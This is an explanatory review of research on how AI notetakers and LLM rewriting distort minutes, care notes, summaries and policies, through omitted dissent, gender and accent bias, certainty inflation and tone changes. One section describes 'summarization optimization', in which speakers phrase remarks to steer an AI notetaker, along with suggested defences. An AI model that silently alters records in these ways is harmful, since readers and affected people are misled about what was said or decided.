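*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well LLM summaries represent minority opinions. 1,000 Americans wrote an opinion on tariffs, and another 1,000 wrote about how AI changes life. All of them also said whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Eighteen LLMs summarised the opinions, and a small model trained on human ratings scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each person. With every LLM, scores were lower for people who thought they were in a minority, by as much as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst LLMs were only 0.07 apart in overall quality.

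The researchers also used software to pick out unusual opinions, such as the view that tariffs help restart conversations about race. On average, these scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone does not explain the gaps. The unusual opinions mostly came from people who did not see themselves as a minority. People who did see themselves as a minority often held fairly ordinary views but expressed them hesitantly, which the researchers think made their contributions easier to overlook.

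These gaps are small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48). A set of written opinions is also not much like a committee in which one member objects and the others outvote her. Nobody appears to have measured how often AI-drafted minutes omit such an objection. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) lists ways of summarising diverse views without "false consensus" among its research priorities.

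Losing dissent from the minutes makes it harder to work out later how real the agreement was. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) puts limits on what an archive can reveal. Suppose it holds *M* decisions that passed. In *D* of them, the records establish that at least one member did not endorse the proposal, and in *E* they establish that every member actively supported it. The true share of decisions that passed without everyone's support, θ, must then satisfy

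*D*/*M* ≤ θ ≤ 1 − *E*/*M*

If a council's records cover 40 decisions, with *D* = 6 and *E* = 10, the share is between 15% and 75%. If the minutes record only "approved", *D* and *E* are both zero, and the share could be from 0% to 100%. A reader who takes silence for agreement will assume it is 0%.

A reservation about one clause or an earlier draft counts toward *D* only if it shows that the member did not endorse the final proposal. In the depot example, Councillor Reid's warning about late crews would not count by itself, because she might still have voted for the closures. The minutes would need to record her vote as well as her reasons.

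The reasons for a dissent can be useful long after the vote. *Living constitutions* (2026), a proposal for involving the public in writing AI models' rules, compares recorded dissent with the dissenting opinions of constitutional courts, which preserve a reasoned alternative that a later majority can adopt. Provided someone recorded Reid's argument, the committee could start from it if the depot closures go badly.

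### The same care notes for a man and a woman

A summary can also describe the same circumstances differently depending on who the person is. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested this with 617 descriptions of older people's needs, which social workers at a London local authority had written between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used Llama 3 to make a copy of each with only the person's gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". The study excluded texts that would no longer make sense, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences did not match in length.

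Four models summarised both versions of every description at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Google's Gemma 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B both date from 2024, while BART and T5, the older models included for comparison, date from 2019. Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women on any measure. Gemma showed the largest differences, including in how often it used these words:

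| Word in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| disabled | 1 | 18 |
| unable | 276 | 373 |
| complex | 105 | 167 |
| require | 1,498 | 1,845 |
| despite | 753 | 478 |
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 |

Gemma tended to describe a man's needs directly. For a woman, it more often began by describing the document, with phrases such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", or wrote that she was managing despite her limitations. In one pair of summaries, the man had been treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, Gemma described an 84-year-old man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as independent and able to maintain her personal care.

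Across all its summaries, Gemma used words about physical health about 5% more often for men than for women, and words about mental health about 8% more often. It mostly left out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men. Rickman checked the output of all four models for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases of a model adding a term that was absent from the original.

The older models produced fewer differences between women's and men's summaries, but these could still be damaging. BART added a sentence to one woman's summary saying she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", and left it out of the man's. "Unwise" appeared 12 times for women and 5 times for men. That difference is not statistically significant, but a care manager reading that woman's file would still see the sentence.

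Since Llama 3 passed the same test, an organisation could reduce the risk by choosing its model carefully. The study does not show whether Gemma's wording changed anyone's care, because no social worker made a decision from the summaries. It also did not compare them with staff summaries of the same notes. Human writers have biases too, and *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI scribes, cites studies in which clinicians' notes were more likely to describe patients from minority backgrounds in stigmatising terms.

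Both 2024 models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reported that over half of England's local authorities were using LLMs to support social workers, but that it was unclear which models. The study therefore cannot show whether any council's files contain this bias. The closest later work is *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), on summaries of life-story interviews. The open models in that study emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women, and were much less likely to identify self-awareness as a value for Black men. Larger models did not necessarily do better.

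### Accents, interpreters and speaker labels

An LLM that works from a transcript can't summarise what speech recognition failed to capture. The usual measure of such failures is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If two people each speak for ten minutes, or about 1,500 words, a gap of ten percentage points between their error rates means about 150 more errors in one person's contribution than in the other's.

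The gaps have been known for years. *TRIDENT* (2025) cites an earlier test by Koenecke and colleagues, in which five commercial speech recognition systems had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Many people expected larger models to solve the problem. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by running 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a mainstream American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

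The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. One was Vietnamese English, where the best system still had a gap of 10 points. In the other, the gap had started to widen again and was back at its historical average of 9.2 points with Meta's November 2025 model. NVIDIA's Canary has an error rate of about 5% on a standard benchmark, but nearly double that for speakers with Cantonese accents or accents influenced by Nkore, a Ugandan language.

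These gaps are for the worst-served accent, so a typical speaker with an accent would experience smaller ones. Some of the systems were designed mainly to cover many languages, and an office notetaker may use a better one. But most of the recordings were of people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe than a meeting. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) found average error rates as low as 12–18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but above 25% in many systems for West and North African accents. Results were worse for conversation and parliamentary speech than for reading. Most systems had error rates above 40% on African names, numbers and financial voice commands, and minutes depend heavily on names and numbers.

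Native speakers can have the same difficulty. Serditova and Tang (2026) analysed more than 3,000 errors that a commercial system made with speakers from north-east England in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*. In social care, Ada Lovelace Institute researchers warned of transcription bias against people with under-represented accents or speech patterns, according to Government Transformation's *Ada Lovelace Institute urges caution over AI scribe use in social care*.

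Speech recognition systems also handle very short answers poorly. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical studies, reports that systems failed on more than 94% of brief "yes/no" cues. Transcripts can also lose meaningful silences. University of Western Australia's *Transcribing speech shapes power and bias* explains that in Wadeye, an Aboriginal community in Australia's Northern Territory, a long pause is part of what a speaker is communicating, but transcripts usually reduce it to an ellipsis or cut it.

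People who speak through an interpreter face an extra risk, because AI scribes can carry the interpreter's mistakes into the record. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers scripted interpreting mistakes into simulated consultations between English-speaking clinicians and Spanish-speaking patients. More than half of the mistakes reached the notes that two vendors' scribes produced. Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words got through more often than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's.

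A wrong speaker label can also distort a patient's account. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* gives the example of a clinician's question recorded as the patient's statement. "Any chest pain?" could enter the note as a complaint of chest pain. Physicians using an AI scribe in practice also reported wrong names and genders, according to *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025).

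These studies mostly evaluate the transcript or the note, and don't follow errors in transcribing one speaker through to the approved minutes. An LLM can repair some errors from context, but if a passage is too garbled to interpret, the easiest way to produce a tidy summary is to leave it out. Speakers whose accents are transcribed less accurately would then have more of their contributions left out of the minutes.

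### Speaking for the summariser

Speakers could also try to influence what the software keeps. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call this "AI summarization optimization", by analogy with the search-engine optimisation that websites use to appear higher in results. A participant might introduce a point as the "key takeaway", keep it short, repeat it, and raise it early or when the meeting moves to a new topic. Many tools produce summaries with headings such as "Action Items", so a remark that uses the same words may be more likely to appear under them. A manager could also use a contrast to play down bad news, as in one of their examples, "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun."

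The essay reports no experiment, and no one seems to have published a test of these techniques in meetings. Evron and Schneier rely on research showing that models give extra weight to certain phrases and to the beginning and end of a text. The European Parliament results only partly support their advice on timing. Speaking first helped considerably with the Claude models and slightly with GPT-5, but with Phi-4 it helped less than speaking last, so a participant who doesn't know which model the notetaker uses would have trouble choosing the best moment to speak. Researchers could test the phrasing fairly simply by adding "the key takeaway is" to randomly chosen remarks in a transcript and counting how often those remarks reach the summary with and without it.

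The essay's suggested defences include disapproval from colleagues, audits after meetings, and software that gives less weight to repetition and stock phrases. Discounting stock phrases could backfire, since people also say "action item" when they are simply assigning a task.

People influenced meeting minutes long before AI. In *AI meeting scribes haven't created new power dynamics — they've automated existing ones*, the writer recalls realising years ago that whoever takes and circulates the notes controls the account of the meeting. A human minute-taker can favour the chair, forget an awkward objection or improve her own remarks, but everyone knows who she is and can complain to her. If a participant phrases his remarks to suit the AI software, his colleagues may not realise that he has influenced the minutes.

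The same phrasing can also make minutes more accurate. A reader who commented on Schneier on Security's *AI Summarization Optimization*, a repost of the essay, had spent years taking minutes at quarrelsome faculty meetings. At the end of each item, the commenter would say aloud what the minutes would record, and there was little argument about them afterwards. The commenter now does this for Zoom's AI summary, repeats the statement if most people disagree with it, and posts the recording and transcript with the edited minutes. Everyone present can hear the proposed wording and challenge it, but a majority could still settle on a version that omits a lone objection, so the objector would have to ask for it to be included.

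## How AI rewriting changes certainty and framing

Minutes can include every speaker and every important fact and still mislead, because readers also rely on how the facts are worded. The table shows four ways a draft could alter the record of the depot meeting, the invented example from the first section.

| Change | Close to the meeting | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | The closures could save up to £2 million. | The closures will save £2 million. |
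| Verb | Councillor Reid said that crews already finish late. | Councillor Reid claimed that crews already finish late. |
| Attribution | The operations manager put the saving at up to £2 million. | The saving is up to £2 million. |
| Order | The committee approved the closures, but Councillor Reid warned of missed collections. | Councillor Reid warned of missed collections, but the committee approved the closures. |

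Leaving out the operations manager makes the saving sound firmer, like the certainty inflation in the first row, because one officer's estimate is presented as a fact about the depots. "Claimed" is a framing shift because it casts doubt on Reid. The two sentences in the last row contain the same facts, but the first leaves her warning unresolved and the second makes it sound as if the committee had dealt with it. A clerk who checks only names, figures and decisions would approve all four altered versions.

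### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often models change the certainty of a text they are supposed to reword without changing its meaning. Suppose that a text *x* expresses its main claim with certainty *c*(*x*), from 0 to 1. If a model turns the original *x*ₒ into the rewrite *x*ₘ, the change is

δ = *c*(*x*ₘ) − *c*(*x*ₒ)

Certainty distortion (CD) is the share of rewrites in which δ is not zero. CD↑ is the share that are more certain than the original, and CD↓ is the share that are less certain. If 20 of 100 rewrites are more certain and 10 are less certain, CD↑ is 20%, CD↓ is 10% and CD is 30%. CD does not measure the size of each change, so going from "probably" to "almost certainly" counts the same as going from "might" to "will".

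Because *c*(*x*) can't be measured directly from a text, an LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compared the texts in pairs. The texts were labeled Text A and Text B, and the judge wasn't told which was the original. It rated on a five-point scale which one expressed the main finding with more certainty. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the two answers favored different texts, the pair counted as a tie.

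To check the judge, Belem and colleagues collected ratings of 240 pairs from 129 people. The raters agreed only weakly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human rating, while a typical person's had a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the others. The judge is therefore at least as good as one typical rater, but neither's rating is reliable enough to show whether a particular sentence became firmer. Averages over hundreds of sentences are more reliable. Random mistakes by the judge would add false changes in both directions, exaggerating the total distortion but making any tilt towards certainty look smaller.

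### Results for single sentences

The main tests used 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. The researchers chose half of the X-ray sentences because they contained a hedge or similar marker. Five models paraphrased each finding and sentence. The models also rewrote the findings as if for *The New York Times* and the X-ray sentences in simple language for a patient. The table gives the distortion for each task, and the last two columns give the ratio of firmer to weaker rewrites.

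| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, for patient | Firmer per weaker, science | Firmer per weaker, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
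| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Claude, Gemini and Qwen strengthened sentences 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them, in both science writing and X-ray reports. GPT-5.4-nano strengthened science sentences about as often as it weakened them, but strengthened X-ray sentences much more often. Llama weakened X-ray sentences more often than it strengthened them.

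One radiologist listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. Qwen's paraphrase attributed the enlargement to the disease. A doctor who relied on that sentence might start treating the patient for the disease.

Rewriting findings as news caused the most distortion. Claude and Gemini often adopted the phrasing of science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the original's "We find". News reports of the same findings written by people differed in certainty from the originals only 23.9% of the time. The comparison is rough because the journalists had more material and different purposes, but it suggests that the models did more than copy the habits of the press.

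Whether a rewrite raises or lowers certainty also depends on how certain the original is. On the scientific texts, every model except GPT-5.4-nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain originals and lowered the certainty of 20–50% of the most certain ones. AI-drafted minutes would therefore be more likely to overstate certainty for a committee that mostly discusses forecasts and risks than for one that mostly approves routine items.

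Larger models still changed certainty often. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, but was slightly higher with GPT-5.4 (46.1%) than with its smallest version. The direction of the change also varied by task. GPT-5.4 made 15.1% of news rewrites firmer and 31% weaker, but it made 16.2% of X-ray paraphrases firmer and only about 3% weaker. An organisation can't tell from a model's size, or from its behaviour on another task, whether it will make claims firmer or weaker. The study does not cover these models' successors.

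Models can also add hedges that the source did not contain. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b often added one before a number, changing "30%" to "roughly 30%". In the minutes of a budget meeting, that would make an exact figure look like an estimate.

### Repeated paraphrases and whole documents

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output, up to five times. Most of the change in the scientific texts came at the first pass, but in the X-ray reports it kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the X-ray sentences after one pass and 40% after five, while the share that models had made less certain barely changed. The X-ray sentences contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones, so the models may have had more left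 to remove, though the researchers did not test this. The result matters for organisations that feed AI-drafted notes into further AI summaries.

Minutes are usually summaries of long texts rather than paraphrases of single sentences. The test closest to this task used 500 academic abstracts and the findings sections of 800 X-ray reports, which the models summarised, paraphrased or simplified. The judge matched each claim in the source with its counterpart in the output, if there was one, and then compared their certainty. In the abstracts, certainty changed in 15–25% of matched claims, and increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. In the X-ray reports, it changed in only 2–5%, and increases outnumbered decreases by a smaller ratio.

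These rates are lower than those for single sentences, but the changes in the abstracts lean much more strongly toward greater certainty. The rates are also less certain, because the researchers have not compared this version of the judge with human ratings. None of the texts were minutes or case notes, so the figures show that certainty inflation is a plausible risk in those records, but not how common it is.

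### Turning one finding into a general rule

A model can also make a claim broader than its source. Suppose an officer reports that missed collections fell at the one depot that tried a new rota, and the AI-drafted minute reads "The new rota reduces missed collections." The minute turns a result from one depot into a general rule, even though it contains no false figure, and a later committee might introduce the rota everywhere because of it.

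Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. They counted three kinds of broadening:

- A result about particular patients became a statement about a whole category. For example, a trial of one diabetes drug, at two doses over 26 weeks, became a claim that the drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.
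- A past result became a present fact. Coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat in one trial, and in the summary it "does not significantly increase" them.
- A finding became a recommendation. A paper whose results supported the use of a Mediterranean diet became advice that doctors should consider it as a preferred approach.

Across all models, the odds that a summary contained such a broad conclusion were twice those for the original abstract. The researchers also compared GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summaries of 100 medical articles with human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries, and the human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. However, the human writers were medical experts writing for other experts, and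 press officers, for example, might have drawn broad conclusions more often.

Some of the changes Peters and Chin-Yee counted are not mistakes, since scientists often report a well-supported result in the present tense. They compared each summary only with its source and did not judge whether the evidence justified each broader claim. That is also a sensible standard for minutes, which should record what the officer reported and not what she could have concluded from it.

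In the 2026 follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues tested whether wording affects how people understand a result. They showed 432 people one-sentence findings in three versions: an unqualified general statement, a past-tense statement and a hedged one. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the same sentences. Across the whole sample, ratings of how widely a finding applied were about a third of a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the unqualified version. Compared with laypeople, psychologists and biomedical researchers read the unqualified claims more narrowly, while both models rated them as broader and more credible.

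The researchers also asked people and the two models how best to report a moderate but statistically significant result. Of the people, 64% chose "This study suggests that" and only 6% chose the unqualified statement. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified statement 52% of the time, and one of its answers included the reason that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek's choices mostly matched the people's. These answers don't show how either model writes when it summarises a document, but they are consistent with a preference for firm wording in ChatGPT-5.

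### Instructions and settings

When Peters and Chin-Yee asked models for a summary that introduced no inaccuracies, most models overgeneralized more often than they did without that instruction. The table shows the share of summaries of 100 medical abstracts that contained a broad conclusion where the abstract had none.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
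| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

A more specific instruction worked better for Belem and colleagues. They added three instructions to the prompt one after another: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and preserve the original's certainty. With all three, average distortion in the scientific texts fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewriting. The first two instructions did not change the imbalance between increases and decreases in certainty, but the third removed most of it.

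That instruction removed most of the systematic error but left many errors in individual sentences. At the rates in this test, someone relying on a single minute would still have roughly a 40% chance of reading a claim firmer or weaker than the original.

Organisations that build their own tools can also change how the model picks its words. Normally it picks each next piece of text partly at random from the likelier options, but with greedy decoding (a temperature of 0) it always picks the likeliest. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased distortion by 9–20%, mostly by making more claims firmer. But Peters and Chin-Yee found less overgeneralisation, with the odds of a broad conclusion 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. The two teams used different models, tasks and measures, and nobody has worked out which difference explains the conflict, so a low temperature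 is not yet a dependable safeguard.

### Changes of tone

Researchers can measure one kind of framing shift by labelling the source and the summary as positive, negative or neutral and counting how often the labels differ. For *n* documents, with source label *f*ₛₒᵤᵣ꜀ₑ and summary label *f*ₛᵤₘ, the framing-change rate is

φ = (number of documents where *f*ₛₒᵤᵣ꜀ₑ ≠ *f*ₛᵤₘ) / *n*

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 1,000 Amazon product reviews and 1,000 broadcast news interviews, using GPT-4o-mini to assign the labels. On the reviews, φ was 14.5% to 16% for GPT-3.5-turbo and two small Llama models, and 34.5% for Phi-3-mini. The most common change was from positive to neutral. On the interviews, φ was 21.9% to 26.2%. Most of those changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions,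 and almost none were between positive and negative.

All four models are now obsolete, and some of the changes must be labelling errors. The best recent evidence is *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, by Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026). In February and March 2026, they collected summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. On average, the articles fully supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%.

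The tone changed much more often than that:

| Tone | Articles with this tone that became milder | Articles without it that gained it |
|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The products differed widely, with Edge reducing anger in 73% of the angry articles and Comet in 42%. The software that labelled anger agreed with people about 80% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain. However, the software's errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference between how often the products reduced anger and how often they added it.

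Calmer summaries may be good for news readers, but Xia and colleagues also point out that readers can use tone to judge how urgent or important something is. This applies strongly to complaints. Suppose a furious resident tells a council officer that this is the fourth missed collection in a row and that nobody ever calls back. The summary "The resident raised concerns about repeated missed collections" is accurate and polite, but a manager who reads fifty such sentences would have trouble working out which residents were close to making a formal complaint.

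The direction of change is less clear when models edit a text instead of summarising it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI revisions of 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021. The students had revised their essays after getting an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. The students' revisions changed the emotional language by less than 5% in most categories. When asked for a general revision, the models used 37–54% more positive words and 24–38% more negative ones.

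The two teams measured different things, so this does not necessarily contradict the browser results. Abdulhai and colleagues counted words that a dictionary associates with emotions, while Xia and colleagues classified the tone of whole texts. An essay can contain more of the listed words and still sound calm. In *CLEAR* (2025), Llama 3.1 moved rewritten arguments slightly towards a neutral tone overall, although it made a few much more positive.

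Models could change an argument even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, and so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. The Claude model removed "perhaps" and wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. The expert's comments may have prompted some of the models' larger changes, but the students had the same comments and generally changed the text less.

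AI summaries may also shift an article's political slant towards the centre. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on summarising 1,000 news articles labelled left, centre or right. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary. Even when the models were asked for faithful summaries, these labels matched the articles' original labels at most 44% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the mismatched summaries were labelled centrist. However, in a separate test, Gemini 3 Pro also labelled too many of the original articles as centrist, so it may have caused part of the apparent shift. The browser study is better evidence because it used the same method to label each article and its summary.

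### Life stories with the painful parts softened

The life-story study from the previous section is the closest of these to social care, because it used people's long accounts of their own lives. *Whose Story Gets Told?* used three small open models to summarise 154 interviews in which Americans divided their lives into chapters. The interview sections averaged about 3,500 words. Three psychology researchers then read eight of the interviews in full and compared them with the summaries.

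The researchers repeatedly noted that the models left out or played down the most serious events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted the death of the speaker's brother. One summary mentioned the murder of a speaker's father as if it were an ordinary detail, and another left out the sexual abuse a woman had described at length. The models most often named resilience, family and personal growth as themes, and the researchers concluded that the summaries were too positive about what people had been through.

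Some summaries were harsher than the accounts they were based on. One man had described doing well at school and then becoming addicted, partly because of his family circumstances, but a model wrote that his whole life had revolved around addiction. Another summary described a Black interviewee who had grown up with few positive experiences of white people as showing "hatred for white people". A sentence like either of these in a care file could affect how every later professional approached the person.

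The prompt probably encouraged some of the positive framing, since it asked the models to focus on how each person found meaning in life and to list their core values. A social worker's template would ask for other things. But the prompt alone is unlikely to explain the omissions, because a brother's death or childhood abuse would almost certainly matter to how someone makes sense of her life. The researchers have no results for the large commercial models because they could not send them such private interviews.

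### Possible causes

Researchers have suggested several reasons for these changes, and have tested only a few of them. The table covers the main ones.

| Possible cause | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Yes | Certainty distortion remained, and increased, under greedy decoding |
| The model believes the claim and so states it more firmly | Yes | Almost no correlation between a model's apparent belief and the change |
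| Shorter sentences have less room for hedges | Yes | Differences in length did not fully explain the distortion |
| Habits of a genre, such as science journalism | Not directly | News rewriting caused more distortion, but plain paraphrasing also caused a lot |
| Training that rewards confident, fluent answers | Not for rewriting | Earlier work on question answering found a preference for certainty |
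| Safety training that favours mild or centrist wording | No | Suggested for centrist news summaries and for the missing account of abuse |

Belem and colleagues tested the first three. The result for random choice is informative because greedy decoding shows the model's most likely wording. If that wording is firmer than the source, chance variation between drafts doesn't fully explain the inflated certainty, and asking for another draft may not help.

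Perhaps the most popular explanation is that training rewards confidence. After initial training on text, developers usually train a model further on people's ratings of its answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters prefer answers that sound confident and apply widely, so models learn to give them. Belem and colleagues cite research in which the scoring models used for this training gave lower scores to expressions of uncertainty. But answering a question is a different task from rewriting someone else's sentence, and a simple version of the theory does not easily explain why models differ. The developers of Claude and GPT-5.4 train both on human preferences, yet Claude's summaries did not generalise significantly more than the originals in the 2025 study, and GPT-5.4 weakened claims more often than it strengthened them in news rewriting.

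Researchers could test the theory with an open model whose developer has published versions from before and after this training. Both versions would rewrite the same hedged sentences, with a few worked examples to show the earlier version what to do. If only the later version changed "could save" to "will save", the extra training would be the likely cause, and developers could try to correct it by rewarding rewrites that keep the source's level of certainty. If both versions made the change, it would more likely come from the texts the model first learned from.

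## What happens when AI revises policies and other standing documents

Unlike a summary, which has to leave out most of its source, a revised policy should keep everything that no one decided to remove. Any change in meaning that nobody ordered is an error, however sensible it looks. These errors can do harm for longer than errors in minutes, because staff follow a standing document, such as an expenses policy or a safeguarding procedure, until someone replaces it.

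### One ordered change and four others

Suppose a council's expenses policy contains this invented clause:

> Staff must submit claims within 30 days. Managers may accept a late claim from anyone who was on sick leave. Staff should travel by standard class. "Staff" includes agency workers.

The finance committee extends the deadline to 60 days. An officer asks an LLM to update the policy, and it returns this version:

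> Staff should submit claims within 60 days. Managers may accept late claims in exceptional circumstances. Staff must travel by standard class. "Staff" means council employees.

| Approved text | AI revision | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| within 30 days | within 60 days | The committee ordered this change |
| must submit | should submit | The deadline becomes advice, so the council has weaker grounds for refusing a late claim |
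| anyone who was on sick leave | in exceptional circumstances | People who were ill now have to argue that their case was exceptional |
| should travel | must travel | Someone who buys a first-class ticket because it is cheaper breaks a rule |
| includes agency workers | means council employees | Agency workers can no longer claim |

The new definition probably does the most damage, because it changes the meaning of every clause that mentions staff, even those the model copied exactly. Changing "should" to "must" resembles the certainty inflation in the previous section, but it creates a duty instead of making a claim sound more certain.

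Nobody appears to have counted how often LLMs make such changes when they revise real policies, but similar errors have occurred in a related task, translating legal text into formal logic. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports that a model turned a permission to close a complaint, if the consumer consents, into an obligation to close it. This happened with an early version of the prompt and did not recur with later ones. The paper also describes models joining conditions with "and" where the law had "or". In a policy, that mistake would require people to meet every condition when any one should be enough.

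Models also use words of obligation differently from people. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compared texts by people and by OpenAI models. The table gives uses per 10,000 words, averaged over a collection of narratives and a collection of answers to questions.

| Expression | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 |

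The models in this comparison were writing new text and had no existing wording to preserve, so they may not show the same tendencies when editing. If they did, they would change "should" to "must" more often than the reverse, and an organisation's policies would slowly become stricter without anyone deciding to tighten them. The tendencies also vary by genre. In student essays, GPT-4o used "need to" 0.3 times per 10,000 words, while students used it 7.7 times. Hart and colleagues did not test policies, so the direction of any bias there is unknown.

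### Rewriting the whole text or editing part of it

An LLM can revise a document by writing out the whole text again, including the sentences that should stay the same, or by making a targeted edit. For a targeted edit, the LLM writes an instruction, such as to replace "30 days" with "60 days", and ordinary software applies it without changing the rest of the file.

Regeneration gives the model many more chances to make a mistake. If it has a probability *p* of changing the meaning of any one sentence, and the sentences are independent, the probability of at least one unwanted change in *n* sentences is

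*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If AI introduces an unwanted change in one of every thousand sentences it rewrites (an invented rate), a 300-sentence policy has about a 26% chance of at least one such change in a single full rewrite and 95% over ten. For a targeted edit to two sentences, the chance is about 0.2%. These figures assume that errors are independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so for the same total number of errors, a given rewrite is less likely to contain any.

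Targeted edits can also change the wrong passage. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) compared editing formats by supplying each with the correct edit, so any failure came from the format rather than the model's judgement. Search-and-replace failed 11 times, always because the text to be replaced appeared more than once in the document and the software changed the first match. If a policy gave 30 days for claims and then 30 days for appeals, an edit meant to extend the appeals deadline could extend the claims deadline instead. Edits that identified the line by number avoided this problem.

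A targeted edit can also be too narrow. If the staff handbook repeats the old deadline on another page, changing a single line leaves that page out of date. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) calls this under-editing, and calls changes beyond the request over-editing. Regenerating a document makes over-editing more likely.

### Microsoft's test of repeated editing

Grading an edited document normally requires a correct version for comparison, and producing these for thousands of edits is expensive. DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft Research test presented in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), avoids this expense by using edits that can be undone. In one example, the model splits a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into a single ledger in date order.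 If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger.

The researchers chained ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, with each result serving as the starting point for the next edit. The reconstruction score after *k* interactions is

RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₖ⸝₂)

Here *s* is the original document, *ŝ*ₖ⸝₂ is the version after *k*/2 round trips, and sim measures their similarity from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote a separate similarity measure for each type of document. For a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not.

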